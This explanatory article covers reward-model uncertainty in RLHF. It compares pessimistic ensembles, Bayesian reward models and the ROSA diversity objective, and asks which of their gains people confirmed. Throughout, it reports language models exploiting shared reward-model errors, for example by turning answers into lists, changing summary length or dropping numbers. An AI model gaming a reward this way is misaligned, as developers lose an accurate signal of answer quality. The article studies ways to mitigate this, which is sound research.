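The sign of the correction depends on where the derivation starts. KL-penalised training can also be described as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior over answers. An answer with reward r then counts as a success with probability exp(r/τ), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. If the reward is uncertain, the probability of success is the average, E[exp(r/τ)]. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the reference model's probability for the answer, which has the same effect as training on the reward

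τ × ln E[exp(r/τ)]

For a Gaussian score this equals mean + variance/(2τ), so uncertainty raises the reward. At τ = 1 the suspicious answer gets 1.78 instead of −0.46. The calculation assumes success and infers which answers could have produced it, so it gives the most weight to the members that scored an answer highly, whereas the adversary favors those that scored it lowest.

Neither correction follows from maximising the average reward. The mean-reward theorem still holds with a KL penalty, so a developer who trusted the ensemble's probabilities and expected to learn nothing more should use the plain mean. The case for pessimism is that the spread of a few neural networks' reward estimates isn't a reliable posterior, and training pushes the model towards answers where that spread is misleading.

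### The ensemble experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five smaller proxies. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic rules, minimum and variance, showed no over-optimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score.

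With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This suggests that the language model was exploiting individual members' mistakes under the mean rule.

That λ is far from the value the later formula would give. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's τ equal to the KL penalty for simplicity, though they note that the two can differ. With a penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50, and the suspicious answer would get a reward of about −127, compared with −1.98 from the exact formula. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. But with five members, even the variance has a typical error of 71%, which a λ of 50 would magnify. Developers who use a small KL penalty therefore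 have to choose the degree of pessimism separately.

Coste and colleagues started every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this makes the members too similar. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

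Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. The researchers used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared these with the original model's summaries. The chosen summaries won 90% of the time with five separately pretrained members, 87.3% with five members that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Diversity among the members may therefore matter more than how pessimistically a developer combines their scores.

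### When every member is wrong

Even separately pretrained reward models in an ensemble made some of the same mistakes. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and left them with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. The reward models had all extrapolated in the same direction, so their agreement made the ensemble appear confident about these answers.

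Adding members to an ensemble doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose every member overrates an answer by 2 points and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of five members is then too high by 2 points, give or take 0.45, and the average of 500 is too high by 2 points, give or take 0.04. The spread between members reflects only their independent errors, so a penalty based on it can't correct the shared one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that when the members' rewards are averaged, the trained model approaches the one that is best for their shared, biased reward as the ensemble grows.

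### Bayesian reward models in 2026

One response is to make the reward model less likely to learn misleading patterns in the first place. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the score as a sum of factors:

reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the answer, and each Φ is that factor's weight across all answers. Both have distributions instead of fixed values. The spread of θ represents ambiguity in people's preferences, while the spread of Φ represents the model's epistemic uncertainty. θ and Φ cannot be negative, and the prior favours values near zero, so most factors should have little effect unless the data support them.

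With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, this method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test set whose worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.49 to 0.12 without any labels for length bias, an error that reward models often share.

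The researchers also used a larger version to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two experts then compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, they preferred the trained model in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%, with ties in the rest. But one expert preferred the original in 42% of pairs and the other in only 20%. The comparison also didn't include a model trained with an ordinary reward model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the Bayesian design.

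*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to process reward models, which score each step of a solution by the chance that continuing from it will lead to the right answer. These models often learn from a strong language model's attempts. If the strong model would succeed from a given step 80% of the time and a weaker one only 40% of the time, the score is 40 percentage points too high for the weaker model. Here too, the members of an ensemble can share an error, because they were all trained on the strong model's attempts.

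Their method puts an ensemble of output layers on one model and combines the scores in two steps. First, a small network, trained on the members' performance on separate data, gives more weight to those likely to be reliable on the problem. Second, the method multiplies each weight by exp(−score/τ), the same factor as in the adversary's distribution, and takes the weighted average of the scores. This average leaves out the penalty on the adversary, so it is more pessimistic than Hahami and colleagues' formula. For the suspicious answer at τ = 1, it would be −1.73 instead of −0.46.

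On four tests of reasoning about images, the method reduced four measures of calibration error by 17% to 28% compared with a standard process reward model. When it chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the standard model and 54.3% for a majority vote. Removing the pessimistic step lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the test. Pessimism is clearly justified here because the researchers had measured the direction of the error. They used the scores only to choose among solutions, not to train the language model.

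### Keeping several answers instead of avoiding them

Uncertainty can also be a reason to give varied answers. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective called ROSA. The language model writes n answers, the method draws a reward function from a distribution, and the whole group earns the highest reward that any of its answers gets:

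maximise: average over R of [max of R(y₁), …, R(yₙ)]

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each gives 1 point to a different answer and nothing to any other. A model that always gives the first answer earns 0.5 on average. If it writes two answers, choosing each at random from the two rewarded ones, at least one matches the drawn reward function 75% of the time, so it earns 0.75 on average. If the first reward function is 80% likely, the best policy for n = 2 is to give the first answer 80% of the time. Training on the mean reward would instead always favour the first answer. The minimum rule would give both answers 0, the same as an answer that neither function rewards.

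In one experiment, eight simulated judges each had a target answer to a maths problem, and only some of the targets were correct. GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with ordinary training on the mean reward and with two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. We can calculate what each of those three would pay for a correct answer:

| Correct judges out of eight | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
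|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.21 | 0 |

An answer that every judge rejects gets 0 under all three rules. When three or fewer judges are correct, subtracting the standard deviation gives a correct answer a lower reward than nonsense, and taking the minimum gives it no reward. ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than the other methods, and models trained with it did better on unseen competition problems when they had several attempts at each.

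This is a hard test for pessimism because the judges disagreed about which answer was right. In the ensemble experiments, the main danger was an answer that some members overrated, and ROSA could still give that answer some of the time in that setting. ROSA also suits tasks where someone can check several attempts. If all eight judges had different targets and one was correct, the best policy would give the correct answer an eighth of the time. Sixteen attempts would then include a correct answer 88% of the time, but a user who saw only one answer would usually get a wrong one.

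### Which gains people confirmed

Most of these gains were measured by another model or against known answers.

| Work | Compared with | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Single reward models | A 7-billion-parameter reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Single reward models | A larger reward model and the language model PaLM 2 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | A standard reward model | People's recorded choices for helpfulness, and pairs of safe and harmful answers |
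| Duan and colleagues, predicting preferences | Standard reward models and ensembles | Recorded preferences |
| Duan and colleagues, training a language model | The model before training | GPT-4.1 and two human experts |
| Qiao and colleagues | Other process reward models | Known answers, with a language model checking the matches for calibration |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, with eight judges | Training on the mean and pessimistic ensembles | Known answers |

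The choice of judge can change the result. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, but it had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could make the same mistakes. PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons, detected more reward hacking. In the only test where people judged a trained language model's answers, they compared them with answers from the model before training, so the test provides no human evidence that pessimism beats ordinary RLHF.

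It is also unclear how much training benefits from better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of uncertain reward model and found that the best one depended on the case, but didn't train language models with them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) improved the identification of reliable scores on three preference datasets, but left broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. Caution at one stage of training may even increase reward hacking at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that this can happen when reasoning models are kept closer to their reference model while training on stored data, then train on their own new answers.
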